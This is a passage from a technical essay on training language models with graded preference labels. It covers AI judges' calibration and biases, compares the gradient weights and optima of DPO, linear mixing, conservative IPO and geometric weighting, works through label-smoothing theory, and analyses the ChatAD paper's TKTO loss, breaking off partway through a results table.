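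Reasoning can still help judges pick winners. It raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' judge on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and the smaller judges in Wang and colleagues' tests usually needed it to choose between two answers. But a graded label also has to show how close the decision was, and when GPT-4o chose between two answers, its squared error was always lowest without reasoning.

Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the resulting scores might restore some of the spread. *Constitutional AI* reported a small gain in accuracy from averaging five chains, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced agreement with people.

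A good benchmark score is also not enough to make a judge's grades useful for training. Melikidze and colleagues tried Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that beat their judge on RewardBench 2. In early experiments, using its rewards as annotation scores made the fine-tuned models significantly worse.

### Labels crowded near 1

Pairwise judges have a similar problem. In 2024, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* relabelled datasets of Reddit summaries and Anthropic conversations using token probabilities from PaLM 2-L, averaged over both orders of the answers. The labels for the favoured answer were concentrated between 0.95 and 1.

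People are much more divided on these data. If at least 95% of people favoured the same answer in every pair, two randomly chosen raters would agree at least 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). They actually agreed only 73–77% of the time on the Reddit summaries and about 63% on Anthropic's data. Many of the labels crowded at the high end must therefore overestimate the share of people who favour the answer.

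Methods that rely on graded labels gain little from them when scores are crowded. At p = 0.95, geometric weighting multiplies the margin by 0.9, instead of the 1 a binary label would give. Linear mixing has a finite optimum, at h = 2.9, but label smoothing with e = 0.05 would give the same optimum without a judge. If nearly every pair has almost the same label, there are also few near-ties to down-weight.

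The paper addressed this by pairing winning answers from the datasets with new answers from PaLM 2-L. The new pairs were more evenly matched and produced many more labels between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper's main training results come from these rebuilt datasets and from a new one on everyday planning, so they may not carry over to a dataset with crowded labels. A mathematical transformation could also spread out crowded labels, but this helps only if 0.96 and 0.99 reflect different strengths of preference.

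### Measured calibration

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge's calibration on 490 pairs, using both the probabilities the judge wrote out and its token probabilities. The table groups the pairs by the probability given to answer A.

| Probability band | Written: average | Written: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
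| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between stated and observed rates was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Token probabilities were severely overconfident in the top band, where A's averaged 0.98 but A won only 61% of the time. A correction could map 0.98 to 0.61. The middle bands are harder to correct because A won less often at 0.69 than at 0.31, and no correction that preserves the order of the labels can fix that. However, these bands may hold few pairs, and the average gaps weight all five bands equally.

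*Constitutional AI* found that its judge's token probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The judge was a pretrained model without preference training, and the test questions concerned helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Either difference could explain the better result, so calibration needs to be checked for each judge and type of data.

Wang and colleagues tested soft labels more closely by comparing them with human vote shares on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. When GPT-4o rated one answer at a time, the squared error was 0.145 with its most likely rating and 0.097 with its expected rating. The error fell to 0.087 when the model compared the two answers on a five-step scale without reasoning. Always guessing 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25 on every pair where the human votes were unanimous.

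Only 961 of the 1,814 MT-Bench pairs have more than one vote, so many of the "vote shares" are one person's choice. The noise from such small panels doesn't invalidate the comparison between methods, but it obscures how far each method is from the true vote share.

The same difficulty affects *OSCAR* (2026), which fitted a curve from judge-based scores to human votes and tested it on held-out prompts. The log loss was between 0.56 and 0.57 for all three versions of the scores, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. This modest-looking improvement could be close to the best possible, because if every pair split people 75 to 25, even a forecaster who knew the exact shares would have a log loss of 0.56.

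### What judges do when people split

Language models' outputs carry some information about human disagreement. In text classification, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human annotators, and that small changes in the prompt affected most models' answers more on those texts. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and found that they were less certain when three human annotators disagreed.

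For preferences between answers, Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the spread of each judge's distribution and the spread of the human votes. On MT-Bench, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.27, except when Llama chose between two answers, where they were near zero. On HelpSteer2's ratings of single answers, GPT-4o's correlations were 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness. On HelpSteer2's direct comparisons, which most resemble the data used for DPO, Wang and colleagues found severe order effects and no correlation with human disagreement. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

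Written confidence can be just as insensitive, with easy and doubtful cases getting the same top score. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It chose 5 for most comparisons. On those, it agreed with human annotators at least 94% of the time when they were confident, but only about two-thirds of the time when they were unsure.

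Even an accurate score of 0.5 from a judge could mean either that the two responses are nearly tied or that people disagree about which is better. Querying the judge again would not settle which, because disagreement among repeated samples from one judge need not reflect disagreement among people.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a judge's log-odds for a pair are d + b + ε, where d is the log-odds that match the human vote share, b is a bias that stays the same across queries, and ε is an error that changes with each query. Averaging the log-odds from n independent queries divides the standard deviation of the error by √n but does not change b.

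Suppose that 70% of people prefer the short answer in the necklace pair, but the judge is biased towards detail and gives the short answer an average probability of 0.35. Querying the judge a hundred times would only estimate the 0.35 more precisely. Label smoothing with e = 0.1 would move it to 0.38, which still favours the long answer. If the same bias affects thousands of pairs, a model trained on them will learn to write longer answers, though perhaps more slowly than from binary labels.

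Order bias is easier to deal with than length bias because swapping the answers reverses its direction but leaves their lengths unchanged. Wang and colleagues told their pairwise judges to ignore both order and length, but order still mattered. When the judges chose between two answers on RewardBench without reasoning, swapping the answers moved Llama's judgement almost four times as far as GPT-4o's. There is little reason to expect the instruction about length to work better. Human labels don't guarantee protection against length bias either, since Lee and colleagues' models wrote longer answers than the starting model whether they had learned from people or from PaLM 2. Both kept their advantage after a correction for length.

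Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. Because the judges shared a pattern that the annotators did not follow, averaging their scores would make the results steadier without bringing them closer to human opinion.

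Correcting a shared bias requires some human labels, and what can be corrected depends on the method. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a small labelled set to match the distribution of a judge's scores to that of human scores. This can correct a judge that gives too many 5s, but two answers with the same score receive the same correction, even if one got that score only because it was long. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also models features that might explain why judges and people differ, and tests which of them matter. Answer length could be one of these features, but the method can correct only for those that someone has thought to include.

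## The mathematics of training on graded labels

Even an unbiased soft label affects training only through the loss the designer chooses. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short necklace answer and the label is correctly set to p = 0.7. Depending on the loss, training on this pair may stop when the model's own probability reaches 0.7, stop well before that, or never stop.

Arrange each pair so that the favoured answer comes first, which puts p between 0.5 and 1, and let h be the margin of the first answer over the second. Write r for σ(h), the model's current probability that the first answer wins. (Here r is a probability, not a reward.) The losses below depend on the model only through h, so their gradients all have the form

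−w · β [∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)]

and differ only in the weight w. A training step raises the first answer relative to the second when w is positive and lowers it when w is negative. When w is zero, the pair has no effect.

### Four losses and their weights

The DPO loss is −log r, which does not depend on p, so w = 1 − r. This weight is positive at every finite margin, so DPO has no finite optimum.

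**Linear mixing** uses −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r). The first term contributes p(1 − r) to the weight and the second −(1 − p)r, and they add up to w = p − r. The weight is zero only where r = p, at

h = log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.7 this margin is 0.85. With uniform label smoothing at e = 0.1, the target is 0.9 and the margin stops at log 9, about 2.2. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes the effect as more stable training towards a fixed distance from the reference model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the optimal probability ratio as the reference model's ratio times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At p = 0.9 and β = 0.1 that factor is 3.5 billion, so the distance is finite but large.

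Linear mixing gives the same average weight as ordinary DPO on a dataset that lists each vote separately. If three of four raters choose the short necklace answer, and the dataset lists the pair four times with one vote each, the average DPO weight is 0.75(1 − r) − 0.25r, or 0.75 − r. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows more generally that the DPO loss, averaged over votes, equals the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, plus a constant. DPO therefore lacks a finite optimum only on pairs whose recorded votes all agree, which includes every pair if the dataset records one vote per pair.

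The margin of 2.2 under label smoothing applies only if every recorded vote on the pair favours the same answer. If 70% of votes favour the first answer and each is smoothed at 0.1, the average target is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the margin coincidentally also stops growing at about 0.66.

At the optimum, the margin equals the label's log-odds, so a designer can set the margin by choosing the label. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets p = σ(γm), where m is the gap between two quality ratings and γ is a scaling constant, so the optimal margin is γm. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead starts from a chosen prompt, builds soft labels from scores for how well each pair agrees with it, and proves that this prompt minimises the linear-mixing loss.

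**Conservative IPO** replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced the version for binary labels, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Write d for h/β, the plain difference between the two log-ratios. IPO minimises (d − 1/(2β))², so d has a finite target even when one answer always wins. Weighting this loss by p and the loss for the reverse order by 1 − p gives

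p(d − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(d + 1/(2β))² = (d − (2p − 1)/(2β))² + constant

The optimum is d = (2p − 1)/(2β), or h = p − ½, and w is proportional to p − ½ − h. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives the target (2p − 1)/(2β) for a margin that already includes β, so its target is 1/β times as large as p − ½. The figures here follow the original derivation.

The two targets diverge when preferences are strong. The target for linear mixing is the log-odds of p, which grow without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.966 moves this target as far as raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 does. The second change moves the target for conservative IPO about six times as far as the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which always wins. IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)),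 which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. They also trained small models on three actions, with one comparison for each pair of actions. DPO put all the probability on the overall winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) treat all these methods as classification and show that IPO is equivalent to a squared loss with a soft label of σ(½), about 0.62. They attribute its finite optimum to the soft label and note that linear mixing has the same benefit, so a finite optimum does not require a squared loss.

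**Geometric weighting** starts from the probabilities instead of the loss. It replaces the winner's probability by π(y₁)^p π(y₂)^(1−p) and the loser's by π(y₁)^(1−p) π(y₂)^p, for both the trained model and the reference model, and ignores the normalising constants. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves (2p − 1) times the original difference, so the loss is −log σ((2p − 1)h) and

w = (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)h))

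For any p above 0.5 this is positive at every finite margin, so geometric weighting, like DPO, has no finite optimum.

| Loss | Weight w | Margin at the optimum | Shift in odds at p = 0.7, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − r | none | unlimited |
| Linear mixing | p − r | log(p/(1 − p)) | 4,800-fold |
| Conservative IPO | p − ½ − h, times 2/β² | p − ½ | 7.4-fold |
| Geometric weighting | (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)h)) | none if p > 0.5 | unlimited |

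Designers tune β separately for each loss, so the last column does not show how far each method moves a model in practice.

### How the weights change during training

The next table gives the weights at two points. At r = 0.5 the margin is zero, as it is at the start of training. At r = 0.8 the margin is 1.39. The figures for conservative IPO leave out the constant factor 2/β².

| Loss | Model's r | p = 0.55 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.95 |
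|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Linear mixing | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Linear mixing | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Conservative IPO | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Conservative IPO | 0.8 | −1.34 | −1.19 | −0.94 |
| Geometric weighting | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Geometric weighting | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The three soft losses have the same weights at r = 0.5, because each formula reduces to p − ½ when h is zero. With the same β, linear mixing and geometric weighting therefore start with the same update and diverge only as the margins grow.

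The weight is negative for pairs on which the model has gone past its target. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.8, linear mixing lowers the short necklace answer relative to the long one, although most people prefer the short one. The model still prefers the short answer, since the margin only falls from 1.39 to 0.85. At p = 0.95 the same model is still short of the target, so the weight is positive. Conservative IPO has smaller targets, so all three of its weights are negative at this margin.

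The gradient weight in geometric weighting never changes sign. A lower p makes the early updates smaller, but they also shrink more slowly as the margin h grows, because the weight falls roughly as exp(−(2p − 1)h), compared with exp(−h) for DPO. At h = 4 and p = 0.7, the weight is 0.067 for geometric weighting and 0.018 for DPO. If each pair had its own parameters and training continued long enough, a pair with p = 0.7 would overtake a pair with p = 1 once both margins reached about 3, and would stay ahead. Geometric weighting therefore gives uncertain pairs smaller margins only if training stops early enough. With linear mixing, the optimal margin is smaller for less certain pairs.

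### What a label of 0.5 means

The losses differ most at p = 0.5. Linear mixing then gives the pair a weight of 0.5 − r, which pulls the margin back to zero from either side. Conservative IPO also pulls the margin back to zero. Geometric weighting gives the pair zero weight at any margin, so the pair has no effect on training.

Pulling the margin back makes sense when someone knows that the answers are equal. Suppose four raters compare a long and a short answer and all four call it a tie. If the model has learned from other pairs to favour long answers, this tie is evidence that it favours them too much. Linear mixing uses that evidence, but geometric weighting discards it.

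Dropping the pair makes sense when nobody knows which answer is better. For instance, an AI judge's order bias can pull a clear pair's label to 0.5. Linear mixing would treat that label as a measured tie and undo something the model may have learned correctly elsewhere. A single number cannot represent both how close a preference is and how reliably it was measured. A designer who has both pieces of information could use linear mixing for closeness and multiply the pair's whole loss by a separate weight for reliability.

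When preferences diverge, an even split is a real measurement, so there is no reason to discard it. But a margin of zero does not treat the two groups equally. The formula from Chen and colleagues shows that at p = 0.5, linear mixing restores the reference model's ratio between the two answers' likelihoods. It does not force them into balance, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* objects. If the reference model produces the short necklace answer a hundred times as often as the long one, so will the optimum.

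When raters can declare ties, a tie can also be modelled as a third outcome. Chen and colleagues built two statistical models of ties into DPO. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, judges call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. In the Davidson model of 1970, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Both models pull the margin of a tied pair towards zero, but by different amounts. Chen and colleagues chose settings under which evenly matched answers tie half the time. With those settings, the weight on a tied pair at h = 1.39 is −0.49 for Rao-Kupper and −0.17 for Davidson, compared with −0.30 for linear mixing. For a clear win, neither model has a finite optimum.

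### A finite margin leaves the probabilities free

A target for h fixes only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, with β = 1 and e = 1/11. At the optimum, the winner must be 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which make the winner one-fifth as likely as it was before training. (The second pair corrects an error in the printed example.) Soft labels limit the growth of the margin, but they do not stop both answers from losing probability to text that no rater has seen.

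*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum for a given table of preference probabilities when the set of answers is finite and all of them appear in the comparisons. Under those conditions, every answer's probability is tied to the others. Preference data for a language model usually cover only a handful of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three actions in which the data compare only two, and infinitely many models minimise the loss. Asadi and colleagues suggest adding a constraint. For example, keeping the sum of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities at its reference value forces the winner's probability up and the loser's down.

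### Does linear mixing fit preferences at the expense of text?

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* raises a more serious objection to linear mixing: it models preferences accurately but produces worse text, which the paper calls an objective mismatch. In its experiments on everyday plans, all the methods predicted the AI judge's choices well on pairs like those in training. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on those pairs to 61.6% on pairs involving GPT-4's plans and 66.3% on pairs involving GPT-3.5's. Linear mixing had the best average accuracy, yet the judge preferred its plans less often than those from DPO or geometric weighting.

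To explain this, the paper uses a bandit problem, a choice among fixed actions with no text involved. There are 100 actions, and the true reward varies linearly across them. The 500,000 training samples come from a distribution with peaks at actions 20 and 70, so one peak lies where the reward is lower. The researchers generated preferences with the Bradley-Terry model and fitted a reward function with each loss. They then computed the resulting policy (the probability of each action) by multiplying the data distribution by exp(reward) and rescaling the result to sum to 1.

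Linear mixing reproduced the preferences accurately, but its most probable action was in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric weighting moved probability to the high-reward region. The paper's explanation is that linear mixing minimises the divergence from the true preference probabilities, and an accurate fit can still leave the peak of the model's distribution in the low-reward region. Greedy decoding depends on that peak because it always takes the most probable next token.

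DPO probably reached the high-reward region because its labels were rounded to the more probable winner, as they were in the paper's language-model experiments. With rounded labels, the better action wins every comparison, so DPO exaggerates the preferences, and the fitted rewards spread apart for as long as training continues. The 100 actions form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so the data contain about a hundred comparisons per pair on average. If each comparison had its own randomly drawn winner, DPO would average over them and learn the same rewards as linear mixing.

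### Would a smaller β solve the problem?

Exaggerating the rewards has the same effect as reducing β, because the policy depends on the reward divided by β. The bandit policy uses exp(reward), which amounts to β = 1. Suppose the reference model makes a low-reward action three times as likely as a high-reward one, and 70% of people prefer the high-reward action. Linear mixing multiplies the odds of the high-reward action by (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.3, so the low-reward action is still more likely. At β = 0.5 the factor is 5.4, and the high-reward action becomes 1.8 times as likely as the other. Any β below 0.77 makes the high-reward action more likely, while the fitted preference stays at exactly 0.7.

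In the bandit, the chosen β causes the problem, not linear mixing. A smaller β can move the distribution's peak because it changes the balance between the reward and the reference model. Lowering the sampling temperature would not help, because it sharpens the distribution around its existing peak.

Ordinary DPO has the same dependence on the reference model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO's gradient weight depends on the margin relative to the reference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that the DPO loss can therefore fall while the model still prefers the rejected answer. Further training can eventually correct this with binary labels, but may never do so with linear mixing, because training can reach its optimum while the model still prefers the wrong answer.

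The 2024 experiments did not test whether a smaller β would also close the gap in language models, so the question remains open. On the planning and Anthropic datasets, linear mixing used DPO's value of 0.1, while geometric weighting used 0.3. The paper tested values from 0.1 to 0.5 on the planning dataset, but only for DPO and geometric weighting. It used the larger value for geometric weighting because that method effectively multiplies β by the average of 2p − 1. With labels around 0.7, a nominal β of 0.3 becomes an effective 0.12, close to DPO's 0.1.

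Linear mixing received no such adjustment. On a pair with p = 0.7, the initial push on the log-probabilities, β times w, was 0.05 for DPO, 0.06 for geometric weighting and 0.02 for linear mixing. Optimisers that rescale their steps would cancel some of this difference, but the comparison still does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training strength.

A smaller β also has drawbacks. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles how far the log-ratios must move to fit a label of p = 0.7, from 8.5 to 17, and halves the initial gradient, so a fair test would need longer training or a higher learning rate. A smaller β also amplifies label errors. If a judge reports 0.95 for a pair on which people split 60 to 40, the optimum at β = 0.1 shifts the odds by a factor of 6 × 10¹² instead of 58, and halving β squares both figures. No value of β makes linear mixing ignore a pair with p = 0.5,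 so the choice of whether to treat that pair as a known tie or an unknown preference remains.

### The best smoothing rate for one label

So far p has been known. With a single vote per pair, the designer can only smooth that vote. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask which smoothing rate brings the vote's gradient closest to the gradient the true p would give.

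The gradient with respect to h is r − t, where t is the training target, and the ideal gradient is r − p. The error is therefore p − t, whatever the model currently predicts. With probability p the vote favours the first answer and t is 1 − e. Otherwise t is e. The expected squared error is

p(1 − e − p)² + (1 − p)(e − p)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives the rate e = 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when people are evenly split.

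At p = 0.7, the best smoothing rate e is 0.42, far above the usual 0.1. A vote for the short necklace answer becomes a target of 0.58, and a vote for the long one becomes 0.42. The average target is 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42, about 0.53, so the expected margin falls from 0.85 to 0.13. Without smoothing, the target averages 0.7 but is always either 0 or 1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Smoothing at e = 0.42 reduces this error to 0.034, of which 0.028 comes from the bias towards 0.5 and the rest from variance.

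The best rate depends on how one measures error. Huang and colleagues show that the gradient is exactly right most often when the rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 0.7, that rate is 0.3, so a vote for the short answer gives a target of exactly 0.7, which happens 70% of the time.

Both formulas require p, and a designer who knew p could use it as the target, with no bias or variance. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why uncertain votes need stronger smoothing than for choosing how much to smooth. Huang and colleagues' practical method, confidence-aware label smoothing, estimates the uncertainty during training. It groups pairs by how far the model's prediction is from 0.5 and counts how often the recorded vote in each group contradicts the model. That frequency, kept below 0.5, becomes the group's smoothing rate. The counts start from a prior value to keep the rates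 from fluctuating too much early in training.

They also work out where this process settles. If the groups separate pairs correctly by their true p, the smoothing rate for p above 0.5 becomes 1 − p, and the model's prediction comes to rest at

1 − 2p + 2p²

If a share p of raters prefers the majority's choice, the model learns to prefer it with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree. This is 0.58 for p = 0.7 and 0.82 for p = 0.9. The model picks the right winner but understates the size of the majority, even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues call this equilibrium conservative.

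### From one label to a large dataset

The theorem balances bias against variance for a single vote, but the balance shifts as votes accumulate. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. The best rate then becomes

e = 2p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p))

which reduces to Huang and colleagues' result at n = 1. For p = 0.7:

| Votes averaged | Best rate | Average target | Squared error at e = 0.42 | Squared error without smoothing |
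|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.034 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.0002 |

With eight or more votes, leaving labels unsmoothed is better than smoothing them at the rate that was best for one vote. Unlike smoothing, which adds bias to reduce variance, corrections for flipped labels remove bias but increase variance.

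A real dataset spreads its votes over many different pairs, so n has no single value. The relevant count is the number of examples that push the same parameters in the same direction. Thousands of pairs may bear on whether people like long answers, and for that tendency the variance nearly vanishes while the bias remains. Very few pairs may bear on jewellery advice, where the single-vote calculation is more realistic. Training on the same votes a second time does not help, because it adds no independent information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is hard to extend to larger batches.

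A smaller β can compensate for the bias at one value of p but not at every value, because smoothing shrinks the margin by a larger factor for close preferences than for clear ones. With e = 2p(1 − p), the average target is ½ + (2p − 1)³/2, so the margin shrinks by a factor of 6.6 at p = 0.7 but only 1.6 at p = 0.95.

*An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) reaches a similar view for ordinary classification, deriving the best rate from a trade-off between estimation and regularisation. Huang and colleagues tested their own rates on logistic regression with artificial data, using the true p for each example. The milder rate, the smaller of p and 1 − p, gave the lowest average test loss, even though there were only two to five training examples per parameter, a setting where heavy smoothing should help most. The rate 2p(1 − p) gave the least variation between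 runs.

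## Combining several quality ratings into one confidence score

Many datasets contain single answers rather than pairs, with separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and style. To train on these ratings, a designer has to combine them into one score and set the threshold for a good answer. *ChatAD* (January 2026) does both with a method called TKTO (time series Kahneman-Tversky optimisation). The paper gives nearly all the constants, so readers can work out what the model is trained to do.

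ChatAD's models answer questions about time series, for example whether a run of traffic counts contains an anomaly. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, gives each answer up to 25 points for format, 50 for correctness and 25 for fluency. A person gives the same answer an overall mark out of 100. The composite score S is the average of the two totals, and the confidence score is

c = σ(0.1(S − 60))

Between S = 58 and S = 62, a hard threshold at 60 changes the label from 0 to 1, while this formula raises c only from 0.45 to 0.55. The formula also softens labels far from the threshold, since c lies between 0.1 and 0.9 for every S from about 38 to 82.

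Near the threshold, a confidence score reduces the effect of rating errors. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 62, but rating errors move S up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. A hard threshold would label the answer bad about a third of the time. The confidence score would usually stay between 0.43 and 0.67, so a rating that was too low would weaken the training signal or slightly reverse it.

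The score c does not estimate how often anything happens. A value of 0.73 does not mean that 73% of people would accept the answer, and ChatAD has no such event against which to check the calibration of c. The steepness of 0.1 is a design choice. With accept-or-reject judgements on some of the answers, one could fit the steepness and the threshold by logistic regression, and c would then estimate the probability that an answer is accepted.

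### What the loss asks of the model

Write τ for an answer's log-ratio and q for σ(βτ). At the start of training τ is 0 and q is 0.5, and q rises as the model makes the answer more likely. TKTO weights a "good" loss, −log q, by c and a "bad" loss, −log(1 − q), by 1 − c:

−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q)

This is linear mixing applied to a single answer, with c in place of p and βτ in place of the margin. The gradient with respect to τ is β(q − c), so training raises the answer while q is below c and lowers it when q is above c. The loss is lowest at q = c. Because both are logistic functions, they are equal when what is inside them is equal, which gives

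τ = 0.1(S − 60) / β

TKTO therefore makes the optimal log-ratio a linear function of the score. ChatAD gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the typical range for β. At β = 0.1 the optimal log-ratio is S − 60, so an answer with a score of 70 should become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, and an answer with a score of 50 should become about 22,000 times less likely. The steepness and β affect the optimum only through their ratio, so doubling the steepness has the same effect on it as halving β.

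The threshold cancels out of the target margin between two answers to the same prompt. Scores of 70 and 80 for the long and short necklace answers give a margin of 0.1 × (80 − 70), or 1. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* would set the same margin if its scaling constant were 0.1. But TKTO also sets a target for each answer's probability, which pairwise losses do not. At TKTO's optimum, no answer with a score above 60 loses probability. This would be an advantage if 60 were the right threshold for every prompt.

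### Two changes from real KTO

ChatAD's two logarithmic losses differ from the standard KTO losses, although ChatAD presents them as the same. Standard KTO measures each log-ratio from a reference point, the model's general drift, and passes the result through a value function that flattens at both ends. TKTO has no reference point, and its losses flatten at only one end.

The second difference matters most when the model's prediction is far from the label. Suppose an answer scores 90, so c is 0.95, but the model's βτ has fallen to −4. TKTO multiplies the gradient by c − q, about 0.93, whereas KTO's factor for a "good" label would be 0.018. If the 90 is a rating error, TKTO keeps pulling the model towards the overrated answer. Soft labels protect TKTO from errors that move a score across the threshold, but do little about a bad answer with a very high score.

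*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compares KTO with cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, for a small network that outputs one probability. It identifies KTO's two changes as the reference point and the separate weights for good and bad examples. TKTO has neither, so despite its name it is closer to logistic regression with soft targets than to prospect theory.

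In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested each of TKTO's two changes separately, using binary labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied, difficult reasoning tasks).

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
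| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |

With the logarithmic loss, the model did worse on BIG-Bench Hard than before preference training. On two other benchmarks, neither change moved the score by more than 0.3 points. These results are a reason for caution about TKTO, but they aren't conclusive. A logarithmic loss with binary labels has no finite optimum, and TKTO's soft labels give it one. Nobody seems to have tested the two changes together, with soft labels, on the same benchmarks.

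### One threshold for every prompt

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows what the threshold ought to be. If the reward for an answer is 0.1S, the optimal log-ratio satisfies

βτ = 0.1S − β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(0.1S/β) over the reference model's own answers to the prompt. In place of β log Z(x), TKTO has the constant 6 (0.1 × 60). The correct threshold is 10β log Z(x), and it depends on the prompt.

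β is again 0.1 in these examples. If the reference model's answers to an easy prompt all score 90, the correct threshold is 90, and training should leave their probabilities unchanged. TKTO instead trains the model to make each answer e³⁰ times as likely, which is impossible because their probabilities already add up to 1. If every answer to a hard prompt scores 40, TKTO lowers the probability of all of them, and that probability has to go to text nobody has rated. Even when half the answers to a prompt score 50 and half score 90, the correct threshold is 89.3, so the better answers should only double in probability.

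Real training stops long before it reaches such targets, but the early updates have the same flaw. Every answer gets a push of +0.45 on the easy prompt and −0.38 on the hard one, and neither push helps the model tell better answers from worse. The problem could be serious for ChatAD, which mixes forecasting, classification, filling in missing values and open questions in one training set. If scores run higher on some tasks than on others, the threshold partly separates tasks instead of answers. ChatAD does not report scores by task, so it is hard to know whether this happens.

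Thresholding ratings for ordinary KTO has the same weakness. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) labeled an answer good if its helpfulness score was 5 and bad otherwise, so answers scoring 4 and 1 got the same label.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) score each answer relative to the reference model's own answers to the same prompt. Estimating Z(x) directly is infeasible for many reward distributions because a few very good answers dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards at β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. They therefore replace an answer's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between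 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z has a known value, β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, this puts the threshold at the 77th percentile. The best answer should become ten times as likely as before, and the median answer about one-fifteenth as likely. These targets are far milder than TKTO's, and a model can meet them all at once. But the method requires generating and scoring several extra answers to every prompt before training starts.

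In a programming test that rewarded code for the share of test cases it passed, the quantile method reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model. The gap to DPO is not large relative to the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points, and there is no comparison with TKTO. Using quantiles would not correct a poor composite score, and two answers to the same prompt with the same S would also have the same quantile.

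### What the ChatAD experiments found

ChatAD compares TKTO with KTO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate reference answers. All three start from the 7-billion-parameter ChatAD model based on Qwen2.5.

| Training | Reasoning score | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.45 | 41.48 | 55.00% |
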